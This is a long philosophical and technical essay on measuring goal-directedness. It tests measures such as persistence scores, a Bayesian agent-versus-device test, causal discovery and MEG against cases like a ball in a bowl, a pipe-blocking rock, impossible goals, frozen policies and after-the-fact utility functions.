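Some objects recover from almost any perturbation but seem to have no goal. The usual example is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push and reaches the bottom from any side. Lee and McShea use the ball to illustrate overbreadth, which they call a recurring criticism of definitions of goal-directedness, citing the philosophers Andrew Woodfield (1976) and Justin Garson (2016).

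The ball's scores for persistence and plasticity make the problem worse. Suppose the bowl is full of honey, so that the ball rolls slowly to the bottom without overshooting. Every move is good and every path is as short as possible, so P and Q are both 1. (The calculations for the ball and the rock in this section are this reference's own.)

In air, the ball swings from side to side. Without friction, it would spend half its time approaching the bottom and half moving away, so P would be 0. If each swing carries it 80% as far as the one before, P is about 0.045, assuming a shallow bowl and friction proportional to speed. *E. coli* has the same value in the band from 500 to 600. Thicker fluid raises the ball's P but can hardly make the ball more goal-directed.

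The correction for chance does not by itself exclude the ball, because R corrects only for influences other than the field that guides the entity. If gravity is one of those other influences, even a ball with no goal would always roll down, so R is 1 and P is undefined. If the slope is instead the field that guides the ball, R is 0.5 and P is 1. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the ball is being guided before calculating P.

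### Replies to the objection

Nagel denied that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed. As Lee and McShea report his view, the ball lacks an internal mechanism in which several parts respond to one another. Nothing inside the ball changes to make up for a push. A homing torpedo does have such a mechanism, because when the target ship moves, the angle of the sound field changes and several parts of the torpedo interact to turn the rudder.

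This reply excludes the ball but not some similar systems. Suppose a pipe joins two open water tanks at the base, and take equal water levels as the goal state. Pouring a bucket of water into the left tank would end that state if nothing else changed, but water flows through the pipe into the right tank until the levels are equal again. A change in one part has made up for a change in another, so the tanks appear to satisfy Nagel's definition, though they seem to have no more of a goal than the ball does. Lee and McShea say that mechanistic accounts largely avoided being too broad, which seems too generous. They also report the philosopher Douglas Ehring's objection that Nagel's definition excludes too much because it can't account for impossible goals.

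Mayr replied by calling a process *teleonomic* if an internal program guides it toward its goal, and *teleomatic* if it reaches its end state through natural laws alone, as the ball does. But bacteria and torpedoes obey the same natural laws, so the distinction depends entirely on what counts as a program.

A toy with a rounded, weighted base stands up again however a child knocks it over. Its designer chose the shape and weight for that purpose, and both are part of the toy. If they count as a program, Mayr's account fails to exclude something that works much like the ball in a bowl. Otherwise, he needs a definition of "program" that covers the chemistry of a bacterium but not the toy's weight. Okasha's doubts about genetic programs suggest that such a definition would be hard to find even for living things.

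McShea responds by accepting the ball as minimally goal-directed. Lee and McShea argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees, citing everyday cases such as sunflowers tracking the sun and a person driving home after a long day, in which the response to the goal seems to strengthen and weaken. These cases make a continuum plausible, but they don't show that the ball is on it, because a property can come in degrees and still be absent from some things.

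The word "minimally" is also hard to defend. On the only two measures McShea has helped to develop, the ball in honey gets the highest possible scores and the bacterium gets a P close to zero. He could reply that P and Q apply only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. That would exclude the ball, but then the measures couldn't show that it is less goal-directed than a bacterium. McShea later suggested that a complete measure might include the complexity of the field. This could produce the ranking he wants, but nobody has worked out such a measure.

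### Could the ball fail?

Another reply is that a system must be able to fail to reach its goal. Many researchers describe goals as attractors, states that a system tends to move toward from a range of starting conditions and despite some disturbance. That description includes both plasticity and persistence, so it counts the ball in a bowl as goal-directed. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object that if a goal is just an attractor, no system can fail to reach its goal, because wherever it ends up is by definition an attractor. Taken to the extreme, this view would make death the main goal of every living thing.

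Suppose the bowl has a dent halfway up the side and the ball comes to rest there. The dent is an attractor, just as the bottom is. An observer who had picked the bottom as the goal would say the ball had failed, but nothing about the ball makes the bottom a more correct place to stop than the dent.

Barandiaran and Rama require more than persistence and plasticity. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. While acting, the system must compensate for disturbances and be able to switch strategies if an obstacle blocks its way. After succeeding, it should move on to something else, and after failing it should adjust, try another method or give up in a way that affects what it does next.

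Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a mistake that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches, and after a delay of a few seconds the baby searches at A again. Babies look more at the people around them just after a wrong search, and some go on to search at B. Barandiaran and Rama base the claim about searching at B on what psychologists told them, because they found little published on what babies do next. The ball in the dent, by contrast, doesn't switch to another route, and if it reaches the bottom it stays there.

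These requirements exclude the ball, the water tanks and the toy, but they also exclude many things biologists and engineers wanted to include. Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in the self-maintenance of a network of habits, so they deny that artefacts such as torpedoes are genuinely teleological, though they allow that people may call them goal-directed. It isn't clear that a bacterium would qualify either, since their account of behavioural goals is built around animals with nervous systems. Their list of requirements also doesn't produce a score.

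### The ball as a device

In the Bayesian test, the ball in honey can replace the walker on a line and make the same ten correct moves from the two sides. If the devices can't sense the slope, the test assigns the ball the same 0.995 probability of being an agent as the walker.

The ball's probability of being an "agent" is lower if the devices include a rule as simple as "move downhill", with one error rate for the whole path. That rule predicts all ten moves correctly, so its likelihood is 1/11. The goal of reaching the bottom predicts them equally well and has the same likelihood, so the probability of "agent" is exactly 0.5. More releases of the same kind wouldn't change this, because both likelihoods are always 1/(N + 1) for N correct moves. The ball is then as borderline as the thermostat, so the measure doesn't exclude it.

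Orseau and colleagues avoid this result for a falling stone because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the stone's parabola. A ball in air gives the same kind of evidence against a goal when it overshoots the bottom of the bowl. Suppose it starts four cells from the bottom, rolls three cells up the other side, then two cells up the first side and one up the other before it returns to the bottom. It makes 16 moves, ten toward the bottom and six away from it.

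If the options at each step are left, right and staying put, an agent that wanted to be at the bottom would have made six mistakes in the 16 moves, which gives the agent description a likelihood of about 1 in 8.7 million. A rule from mechanics that uses both the ball's speed and the slope predicts all 16 moves and has a likelihood of 1/17. The odds are therefore about 500,000 to 1 in favour of "device".

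A ball in honey doesn't overshoot, so the experimenter can't use overshoot as evidence to exclude it. The experimenter instead has to find a situation in which rolling downhill and seeking the lowest point lead to different moves, such as one with a second, deeper hollow beyond a low ridge. Suppose the experimenter adds this hollow after the first ten moves, then twice releases the ball five cells up the slope between the old hollow and the ridge. The ball makes ten moves in total down into the old hollow, all away from the deeper one.

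An agent that knew the layout and wanted to get as low as possible would have gone over the ridge, so only ten of the ball's 20 moves now fit that goal. The rule still predicts all 20, and the odds in its favour are 184,756 to 1. An observer could restore the tie by assuming that the ball's goal is to be lower after its next move, but that goal predicts nothing that the rule doesn't.

The Bayesian test can exclude the ball only if the devices include the right rule and the history includes a place where following the slope is a bad way to get low. A smooth bowl of honey has no such place, so the test cannot exclude a ball there.

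### Following a slope or seeking a result

In causal discovery, the result depends on how the analyst models the slope. If the analyst treats it as an ordinary variable that affects which way the ball rolls, tilting the floor changes the ball's direction but not the fixed rule that connects slope to direction. No arrow points into that rule from another mechanism, so the algorithm finds no agent.

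The analyst could instead draw only two variables, the direction in which the ball rolls and its height afterwards. The tilt of the floor is then a mechanism, because it determines how direction affects height. If the experimenter reverses the tilt for a whole series of runs, the ball rolls the other way in each run, so there is an arrow from the mechanism for height to the mechanism for direction.

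That arrow is terminal only if it disappears when the experimenter cuts direction off from its effects. With only two variables, the experimenter does this by leveling the floor, so that the ball's height is the same whichever way it rolls. The ball then has no tendency to go either way, and raising or lowering the whole floor doesn't change that, so the arrow disappears. Height has no further effects to check in this graph, so the algorithm labels the ball's direction a decision and its height a utility.

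Adding the ball's position to the graph reverses the result. The experimenter can now leave the floor tilted but stop the ball's direction from affecting its position, by putting the ball in the same square whichever way it starts to roll. When Kenton and colleagues' mouse always ended up in the right-hand square, it had no reason to respond to where the cheese was placed. But the ball still starts to roll downhill, and it starts the other way when the experimenter reverses the tilt. Because the ball responds to the tilt even when its direction has no effect on where it ends up, the arrow isn't terminal and the algorithm finds no agent.

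This is the best reason any of the measures provides for excluding the ball. The experiment distinguishes the mouse, which responds to what its choice will bring about, from the ball, which responds to the force acting on it. But it works only if the analyst includes position as a separate variable and the experimenter can control position independently of the tilt. Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem doesn't help an analyst who has drawn the two-variable graph, because it assumes that only decisions have terminal arrows pointing into their mechanisms. The criticism that nothing defines a mechanism also applies here.

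### Moves the ball couldn't have made

MEG has no device hypothesis, so a simple rule that predicts the ball's moves can't count as evidence against a goal. If the analyst treats the direction of each move as the decision and gives a utility of 1 to every move that ends lower, the ball in honey scores 0.69 nats per move, the maximum for two options, because it always moves lower. Ten moves give 6.93 nats, the same as for the walker.

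The score depends on treating the ball as if it could roll uphill. MEG compares the ball's behaviour with that of something that rolls uphill half the time, which a ball at rest on a slope can't do. If the analyst counted only physically possible moves, the ball would have one option at each step. Choosing at random would then always produce the ball's actual move, so MEG would be zero.

Scoring the ball zero because it has only one physically possible action would exclude far too much. Any deterministic system, including a robot running a fixed program, has only one physically possible action in a given state. To give the robot a positive score and the ball zero, the analyst needs another sense in which the robot could have acted differently. One candidate is that a different program would have made the same body act differently. But a different distribution of weight inside the ball could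 also make it roll differently, so the analyst still has to explain why the program counts and the weight distribution doesn't, which is the difficulty Mayr faced.

Calculating MEG under interventions wouldn't exclude the ball. If the experimenter moves the low point from side to side, the ball follows it every time, so a single model of something that seeks low places predicts its moves perfectly. The experiment that disconnects direction from position wouldn't help either. Once the ball's moves no longer affect its height, MEG for height is zero by definition. The same would be true for a mouse, so MEG couldn't distinguish a mouse that stopped responding from a ball that kept responding.

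### The rock in the pipe

The ball at least responds to changes in its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that doesn't, but happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A rock of any other size would reduce the flow of water less, so this one is an accidental optimum, a system whose fixed behaviour is the best for some outcome although nothing made it track that outcome.

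The causal test excludes the rock because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and water would get past it. A plumber who wanted to stop the flow would adapt by choosing a bigger plug. In the causal graph, no arrow runs from the width of the pipe to whatever sets the size of the rock.

The answer is less obvious if the analyst includes the process that put the rock there, as Kenton and colleagues do for a thermostat. Suppose a stream carries stones of all sizes toward a pipe that narrows slightly along its length. Small stones wash through and very large ones never enter, so the stone that gets stuck always fits. A wider pipe would catch a bigger stone, so the size of the blockage would change with the width of the pipe.

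The requirement that excluded the ball can exclude this process too. If the experimenter adds a bypass that keeps the total flow the same whichever stone gets stuck, a wider pipe will still catch a bigger stone. That response doesn't depend on the stone's effect on the flow, so the arrow isn't terminal. The arrow would be terminal with a plumber, because a plumber who knew about the bypass would have no reason to change the plug. The only reason Kenton and colleagues give for rejecting the rock is that it doesn't adapt, but adaptation alone wouldn't distinguish the plumber from the stream.

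### Is the charge against the Bayesian test fair?

Kenton and colleagues claim that the Bayesian test may mistake the rock for an agent. The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used in their experiments offer a way to check this claim. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes and only one size blocks the pipe. The rock's size is its output, and blocking the pipe is the only candidate goal.

After one measurement, the agent likelihood is 1/2 and the device likelihood is 1/10, so the probability that the rock is an agent is 83%. After ten measurements of the same rock, the likelihoods are 1/11 and 1/92,378, and the probability is 99.99%. The later measurements add no new information, since the rock's size stays the same from hour to hour. They raise the probability only because the device formula has more unknowns to fit than the agent formula.

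The charge is therefore correct for these formulas, but it is weaker against devices as simple as the rock. If the devices are ten fixed rules of the form "always be this size", with equal weights and a shared error rate, the probability of "agent" is 91% with one candidate goal and 50% with ten equally weighted goals that each favour a different size.

In the general version of the test, the weights depend on description length, so the result depends on how precisely the rock fits. A device description has to state the rock's size. A goal description can take the size from the width of the pipe, which is part of the environment and adds nothing to the description's length. Stating one size out of a thousand takes about ten bits, and the goal of blocking a pipe would be hard to describe in so few. If the rock fitted to within a millionth of a millimetre, the goal could be the shorter description.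 That result is reasonable, because a fit that close would make most people suspect somebody had shaped the rock.

The test also allows the history to include a wider pipe. Suppose the experimenter measures the rock five times in the original pipe and five times after fitting a pipe that needs the next size up. The hypothesis that the rock has the goal of blocking the pipe now gets five predictions right and five wrong, while the hypothesis that it is a device that ignores the pipe predicts the same size each time and is right all ten times. The odds become about 1,800 to 1 in favour of "device". The charge is therefore fair when the test is used on whatever record happens to exist, which is how Orseau and colleagues present it, but it does not show a fault in comparing agents with devices.

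### Why the rock gets the maximum MEG

MEG gives the rock the highest possible score if the analyst treats its size as a decision and only its actual size blocks the pipe. With ten possible sizes, that score is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If four of the ten sizes blocked the pipe equally well, the score would be ln(10/4), or 0.92 nats.

The score of 2.30 nats correctly measures how unlikely the fit was to happen by accident, because a rock of random size would fit one time in ten. But it is a mistake to ignore that the example was chosen because the rock fit. If a thousand rocks rolled up to a thousand pipes, about a hundred would fit, and anyone who picked one of those hundred would find a maximum score. MEG does not correct for this selection.

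Changing the conditions solves this problem for the rock, though it didn't for the ball. If half the runs use the original pipe and half use a pipe that needs a different size of plug, the rock's MEG is 0.51 nats under a single model for both. If the runs are split equally among ten pipe widths, each needing a different size of plug, the rock fits one time in ten, which is no better than a random choice, and its MEG is zero. A plumber who always picked the right plug would still have the full MEG of 2.30 nats.

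The analyst could also refuse to treat the rock's size as a decision, which seems natural, but MEG has no test of which variables are decisions. MacDermott and colleagues let the analyst leave a system's own actions out of the target variables, which avoids one trivial source of high scores. This doesn't exclude the rock, because the target is the flow of water, not the rock's size.

### The price of excluding them

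| Measure | Ball in honey | Rock that fits | What it takes to exclude them |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Both 1 | No score for size, because the size never changes | For the ball, treating the slope as a background force |
| Bayesian test | 0.5 against the rule "move downhill", 0.995 against devices that can't sense the slope | 83% "agent" after one measurement | Devices that include the right simple rule, and a history in which the rule and the goal predict different behaviour |
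| Causal discovery | An agent or not, depending on the graph | Not an agent | For the ball, drawing the slope as an input, or controlling position separately from the slope |
| MEG | Maximum | Maximum | For the rock, varying the width of the pipe; for the ball, denying that its direction is a decision |

Only causal discovery excludes the rock on its own, and it also provides the best argument for excluding the ball, but that argument would presumably exclude a bacterium too. An experimenter could carry a bacterium back to the same spot after every run, whichever way it swam, while the attractant continued to vary around it. A mouse that understood it would always be returned would stop caring which way it went. The bacterium would presumably still make longer runs whenever the concentration rose, because its receptors respond to the chemical and not to what swimming achieves.

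This standard excludes an individual bacterium as well as the ball. Kenton and colleagues could readmit the bacterium by including the process that created it, since natural selection would probably not have maintained the swimming rule if swimming had never brought bacteria to food. No similar process shaped the ball to reach the bottom of the bowl. But including that process makes the bacterium's goal depend on its history, which philosophers in Nagel's tradition wanted to avoid.

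## Do the measures recognise goals that are absent, impossible or built in?

People can pursue imaginary things, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this as a problem for accounts of goal-directedness based on negative feedback. As Lee and McShea report his argument, an imaginary thing can't send out signals that correct the course of the person pursuing it. Scheffler called this the problem of the missing goal-object.

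Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's account excludes the pursuit of goals that nobody could achieve. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its parts until it reaches the goal state. Someone looking for a fraction whose square is exactly 2 fails this requirement because no such fraction exists, yet a person can still search for one methodically.

Tugby discusses a wider problem of failure, which also covers ordinary goals that a system happens never to reach. In another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. Defining the cat's goal by what it would have pursued if given the chance accounts for the missing mouse, but it also counts a bowl of cream as a goal, because the cat would have gone for that too, even though cream wasn't its goal when it crouched there.

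### Distance to something that isn't there

Without a location for the goal, P has no good moves to count and no chance rate, and Q has no starting distances or completed journeys.

The natural substitute is the place where the knight believes the Grail is. Suppose he lives in village 10 on a long road of numbered villages. He hears that the Grail is in village 0, walks there and finds nothing, then hears that it is in village 20 and walks there. With R at 0.5, his P depends on which location the analyst uses.

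| Location used as the goal | Good moves | P |
|---|---|---|
| Village 0 throughout | 10 of 30 | −0.33 |
| Village 20 throughout | 20 of 30 | 0.33 |
| Wherever he believes the Grail to be | 30 of 30 | 1 |

Calculating Q from his beliefs also gives 1, because he takes the shortest route each time. But the analyst needs evidence about what he believes, and has to divide the track wherever he changes his mind. The analyst can ask the knight what he believes, but can't ask a bacterium. Inferring the beliefs from the track alone would be circular, because every straight stretch of road leads to some village, and the analyst could always assume he meant to go there.

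A searcher often has no particular place in mind. If Lee and McShea had left out the heat source, their volunteer would probably have searched the plate in much the same way for some time. His recorded moves beyond the range of the heat, where his P was 0.20, come close to this case, but the same moves on a plate with no heat source would have no P. A measure of searching would have to count something else, such as how rarely he returned to points he had already tried.

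P works better for an impossible goal that has a location. The person looking for the fraction might try 3/2, then 17/12, then 577/408, whose squares exceed 2 by 0.25, 0.007 and 0.000006. Every step gets closer, so P is 1 for any chance rate below 1. Q has no value because the search never ends. P also works for ordinary failure, as long as the system gets closer to its goal before it fails. Ehring imagined a bird of prey that systematically wounds its prey instead of killing it. An analyst can count the bird's moves toward its prey but can't tell from them whether it is trying to kill or to wound.

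### When trying makes no difference

MEG is zero for any utility that a system's decisions can't affect, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a desirable property of their measure. The knight's MEG for finding the Grail is therefore zero, because the Grail doesn't exist and none of his decisions can change whether he finds it. Zero is a sensible answer for the neighbour with the umbrella, who isn't trying to change the weather. But someone who dances to bring rain is trying to change it, and his MEG for rain is also zero.

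MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goal-directedness, for example because the analyst didn't measure the right variable. This warning helps little with the Grail, because the analyst has chosen the right variable but its value is the same whatever the knight does.

A utility over intermediate steps does give him a positive score. Suppose the knight reaches a crossroads where four roads each lead to a different castle. His map marks one of them, and he always goes to the marked one. Over many journeys, the map marks each castle equally often. If the target is only the castle he reaches, MEG is still zero, because he reaches each one a quarter of the time, as he would by choosing at random. If the target also includes the castle marked on the map, MEG is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

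That score is good evidence that he follows the map. But a courier with orders to visit the marked castle would also get 1.39 nats, so scoring the intermediate steps gives a positive result only by measuring a different goal. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about means and ends doesn't solve this, because even where its condition holds, it guarantees only that MEG for the means is at least as high as MEG for the end, which is zero here.

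An analyst could instead calculate MEG in an imaginary world where the Grail is always in the marked castle. Following the map would then always succeed and random choice would succeed one time in four, so MEG for getting the Grail would be 1.39 nats. This calculation keeps the knight's goal but departs from the published definition, which uses the system's actual environment. It also requires the analyst to specify what the knight believes.

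### The cost of a false belief

The general version of Orseau and colleagues' test can represent such beliefs. Its agent plans with a model of the environment, which may be imperfect or a mixture of possible environments that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. An observer can therefore describe the knight as wanting the Grail and believing it is in the north castle, whether or not there is a Grail. However, the formula for agents sums over different goals within one shared model of the environment, so to compare different beliefs the observer has to sum over different models as well. The experiments used one known map and four real balloons, so they didn't test such beliefs.

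Extra candidate beliefs make the agent description less probable. When the triangle took ten steps straight toward the only candidate balloon, the odds were 26 to 1 in favour of "agent", a probability of 96%. If the ground is empty, the observer can consider that the triangle might believe there is a balloon in any one of 100 cells. With equal weights, and ignoring the small contributions of the 99 cells that fit less well, the agent likelihood falls to a hundredth of its earlier value and the probability of "agent" drops to about 21%. As with extra candidate goals, the penalty is limited, here to 4.6 nats, so evidence from a longer or more complicated route could outweigh it.

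Some false beliefs carry a much smaller penalty. If the knight thinks the Grail is equally likely to be in any of ten castles, the observer can predict his whole route from that one belief, because he'll visit the castles in an efficient order and skip those he has already searched. If the observer instead allowed every possible ranking of the castles from most to least likely, there would be 3,628,800 rankings and the penalty could reach 15.1 nats.

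Attributing beliefs also helps identify the goal of Scheffler's cat. Wanting a mouse explains why the cat crouches at a mousehole if it believes, sensibly, that mice come out of such holes. Wanting cream explains it only if the cat expects cream to come out, and an observer can reasonably give that belief very little weight. This seems better than asking what the cat would chase, but it depends on the observer's judgement of which beliefs are plausible, because a strange enough belief could make almost any behaviour look sensible.

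Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo made beliefs part of the definition of an agent in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a series of decisions in which the agent gets only clues about its situation. For example, a mouse might smell which direction the cheese is in without knowing its own position or the cheese's. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the definition applies to Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current internal state, and the test is whether that state can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden facts.

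One of the knight's internal states might represent "probably in the north castle" and another "probably in the east castle". Finding the north castle empty should move him from the first state to the second, and in each state he should take the best road given what he believes. Neither condition requires the Grail to exist. But Biehl and Virgo require the actions to be optimal, so a knight who sometimes took a wrong turning would fail, whereas MEG and the Bayesian test allow for mistakes.

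Tugby mentions an older proposal that an inner representation determines a system's goal even if the system never reaches it. He objects that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have literal representations. Biehl and Virgo avoid this objection by asking only whether an interpretation fits. Their account therefore applies to simple machines, but it leaves open whether those machines really believe anything.

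### News of the Grail

Causal discovery deals with a missing goal more directly than the other formal measures, because the experimenter can supply the missing object and see how the knight responds. The experimenter could put a convincing Grail in the east castle and tell him about it. Suppose he changes his route, but stops responding to such news once he learns that his choice of road doesn't affect whether he gets the Grail. The algorithm would then label his choice of road a decision and getting the Grail a utility.

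It can't do the same for an impossible goal. No experimenter can make a fraction whose square is 2, so no two conditions can make different fractions succeed. The correctness theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the experimenter can set up any such conditions. The experimenter could change which answer a judge accepts, but that would test whether the person wants the judge's approval.

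How the system learns about the change also matters. Kenton and colleagues let an agent learn from repeated trials, and note that an experimenter can simply tell a human about new consequences. If the knight learned only from trials, and every road had always ended without a Grail, he would have no reason to prefer one road to another. But a forged letter saying the Grail was in the east castle could send him there at once, even though nothing there had changed. An experimenter who studies only the real effects of his choice will miss that his route depends on what he thinks the choice will achieve.

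### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Some systems have a goal built in and can't adapt when the means of reaching it change. A thermostat can compensate for an open window, but if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. P falls from 1 to −1 if the temperature had been moving steadily toward the setting and now moves steadily away.

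This is why Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They generally treat a frozen policy, one that no longer changes after training, the same way. They accept that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. This is plausible for the thermostat. Its rule connects a temperature to a switch and would be the same whatever the switch controlled. The designers chose the rule because the switch controlled a heater, so without them we can't explain why the rule suits the goal.

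The objection is that persistence is a property of the system as it is now, which is also how Nagel's tradition treats goal-directedness. Two identical thermostats, one made in a factory and one formed by a freak accident, would hold a room at the same temperature and respond identically to every disturbance. P, Q, MEG and the Bayesian test would therefore give them the same results in the same conditions, but only the factory-made thermostat has designers who would have adapted it.

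A measure that counts the creation process as part of the system can also attribute the wrong goal to the finished system. Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch cheese that is always on the right, and it learns only to go right. The robot would have learned a different policy if the cheese had been on the left, so the robot and its training together respond to where the cheese is. But once trained, the robot goes right wherever the cheese is. Anyone who assumed its goal was to fetch cheese would wrongly predict what it does when the cheese is on the left.

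Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's policy network easiest to describe by its goal, but by Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network alone isn't an agent. The frozen network can answer moves by opponents it has never met. But if a tournament announced that the player with less territory would win, the network would go on playing as before, while a human player would change strategy.

Both classifications are useful. The frozen network can compensate for its opponent's moves, but it can't respond to a change in the effects of its own moves. The ability to compensate may matter more to someone facing a deployed system, because a guided weapon with a fixed policy can still follow its target.

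### Adapting within a conversation

A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour in response to its context, the text it is given. If a user tells the model that a command that used to save files now deletes them, it may stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. A language model that does so would seem to qualify for the same reason.

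Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. If it is the rule that maps the whole context to the next output, the weights fix it and the warning is just another observation. But the policy can change as the context fills with earlier rounds of a task if it is defined as the way the model acts in each round. Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials favours this second definition, because it lets the mouse adapt based on earlier episodes without requiring its way of learning to change as well. It would be inconsistent to count the mouse as an agent but not the model because the model's way of learning is fixed. The adaptation may disappear when the context is cleared, however. In that case, the agent is the model together with its context, and the weights alone are still a frozen policy.

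An experimenter could test this with a text version of the mouse on ice. The model would choose left or right, read where it ended up and whether it got the cheese, and play many rounds in one context. Changing sides after the cheese moved would be only half of the evidence. The experimenter would also have to put the model in the right-hand square whatever it chose, let it learn that its choices had no effect, and then move the cheese again. If its choices still changed with the cheese's position, the arrow wouldn't be terminal, and the algorithm would find no agent.

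That result would need careful interpretation, because once the choice has no effect, following the cheese has no disadvantage, and a person might well keep doing it out of habit. The rule about ties in Kenton and colleagues' proof excludes such cases, but neither people nor language models reliably follow it. A small penalty for changing sides would make the test fairer. If a model changed sides despite the penalty when doing so could win it the cheese, and stopped when it couldn't, it would be responding to what its choice achieved.

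## Can any of the measures rule out a goal invented after the fact?

A tap that drips seven times in an hour does the best possible job of dripping at exactly those seven moments. Nobody thinks the tap was trying to do this, but a utility function that gives 1 to that pattern of drips and 0 to every other pattern fits its behaviour perfectly. The same trick works for anything, which leads to the triviality objection:

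1. Any utility function can count as a goal.
2. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to all others.
3. The behaviour is optimal for that utility function.
4. A system has a goal if its behaviour is optimal for some utility function.
5. Therefore every system has a goal, and saying that a system has one tells us nothing about it.

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Someone who wants to keep talking about goals has to reject premise 1, by limiting which utility functions count, or premise 4, by requiring more than a good fit. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every proposed measure needs a way to avoid the objection.

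### Naming the goal in advance

Lee and McShea's formulas need a goal whose location the analyst already knows, which avoids the objection only if the analyst names the goal before looking at the tracks. Suppose an analyst watches a random walker on a line for ten moves, sees which way it mostly went, and then decides that its goal lies far off in that direction. If the analyst had chosen the direction beforehand, P would be zero on average. Choosing it afterwards raises the average to 0.25. With 100 moves the average is 0.08, which is still higher than P for *E. coli* in any of the nine central bands. The objection does not undermine the bacterial result, because over 26,000 moves choosing the direction afterwards would add only about 0.005 to P.

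Q offers less protection against invented goals. Lee and McShea call the bacteria's finishing line "arbitrarily designated", and moving it from 300 to 100 lowered Q from 0.71 to 0.50. The concentration of attractant keeps rising beyond both lines, so the bacteria had no reason to stop at either. Q was therefore fairly high for two destinations that the researchers had made up. Higher concentrations are treated as the goal because biologists already knew that the chemical attracts *E. coli*, which neither formula can show.

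### Leaving out the system's own actions

MEG is more vulnerable to invented goals when the utility function is unknown, because the analyst then searches a whole class of functions for the one that best fits the behaviour. If the class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same situation, gets the maximum score. The analyst can invent a utility function that gives one point whenever the system does what that policy would do. Only this policy earns every point, so no more random policy can earn as much. The policy therefore belongs to MEG's family of models and predicts its own actions with certainty, which gives the highest possible score.

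For example, a language model that always picks the most probable next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score 1,082 nats for a text of 100 tokens, whether the text was a proof or gibberish. MacDermott and colleagues agree that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful.

MEG avoids this result by letting the analyst choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as the squares an agent visits on a grid. But excluding the actions isn't enough if the remaining variables reveal them. The mouse that always goes left has a MEG of zero for getting cheese. Suppose the analyst adds the cheese's position to the targets and invents a utility function that gives 1 for getting cheese on the left or missing cheese on the right. Going left every time is now the only optimal policy, and the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 nats.

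The analyst can't simply forbid adding what the system observed to the targets, because the robot that fetches a ball of the requested colour gets a positive MEG score only if the targets include the request. But such additions also let a habit count as a goal, so someone still has to judge that fetching the requested colour is a sensible goal and that getting cheese only on the left is not. The CliffWorld experiments restricted the utility function more tightly by having it score one square at a time, so it couldn't reward a particular move between two squares.

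Leaving out too much causes the opposite error. Suppose a mouse always goes to water, which is on the left or right independently of the cheese, and the analyst records only whether the mouse gets cheese. The mouse gets cheese half the time, so its MEG for cheese is zero, although its MEG for water would be 0.69. If the water were on the same side as the cheese on 80% of runs, the mouse would score 0.19 for cheese and appear to be seeking cheese but sometimes choosing the wrong side.

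MacDermott and colleagues mention that penalising complicated utility functions is another way to avoid the objection. They don't calculate a penalty, but their results allow a rough estimate. For the CliffWorld agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, the fitted utility function scored 26.1 nats and the official reward 2.4, a gain of 23.7. If the fitted function could take one of three values on each of the grid's 40 squares, stating it would take 40 × ln 3, or 43.9 nats, which is more than the gain. But the penalty applies only once, while each further run adds another 23.7 nats, so the fitted function would be ahead after two runs. A complexity penalty therefore protects well against goals fitted to a short record, but much less against goals fitted to a habit that the system repeats.

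### Charging for complicated goals

Premise 4 fails under the Bayesian test, because a goal has to predict the behaviour better than a device description does, after a penalty for the length of each description. In the balloon experiments, the observer could choose among only four goals, so it could not invent one afterwards. The general version allows every computable utility function, including those that reward the system's own outputs, so it allows the tap's invented goal. But that utility function has to list the seven moments, as a device description would, and then add that dripping at them is the goal. The goal description is therefore slightly longer than the device description and predicts nothing extra, so it cannot score higher.

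This answer is principled because it applies the same standard to every goal, but it depends on how the observer measures length. In the universal prior that Orseau and colleagues consider, each extra bit halves a program's weight, and running time has no effect. The prior covers an *interpreter*, a program that takes any utility function, works out the best action at each step and outputs it. An interpreter followed by a utility function turns inputs into outputs by a rule, so it counts as a device. If the interpreter is c bits long, every goal has a matching device c bits longer than the goal's own description. The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

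Suppose a goal takes 40 bits to state and the shortest rule that produces the same behaviour without planning takes 60. With a 100-bit interpreter, the device with the shortest description is the 60-bit rule, and the odds in favour of "agent" are about a million to 1. With a 10-bit interpreter, the shortest description is 50 bits (10 for the interpreter and 40 for the goal), and the odds fall to about 1,000 to 1. With a 2-bit interpreter, the odds are 4 to 1.

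The interpreter's length depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters description lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. In most uses of a universal prior, enough data will outweigh this difference. Here, once the goal and the device both predict every action, further actions don't change the odds between them, so the choice of language can permanently affect which explanation is favored.

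The *speed prior* weakens the bound by penalizing programs for running time as well as length. A device that plans then gets a large penalty, because planning is slow. But the agent description gets its best actions with no penalty for computing them, which creates the opposite bias.

Suppose the prior adds one bit for each doubling of running time, and a system follows a 60-bit rule that takes about a million steps to run. Describing the system as a device takes 80 bits, 60 for the rule and 20 for the running time. An invented goal of "doing whatever this rule outputs" might take 70 bits, 60 for the rule and 10 for the wording, with none added for running time. The odds would be about 1,000 to one in favour of "agent", whatever the system was doing.

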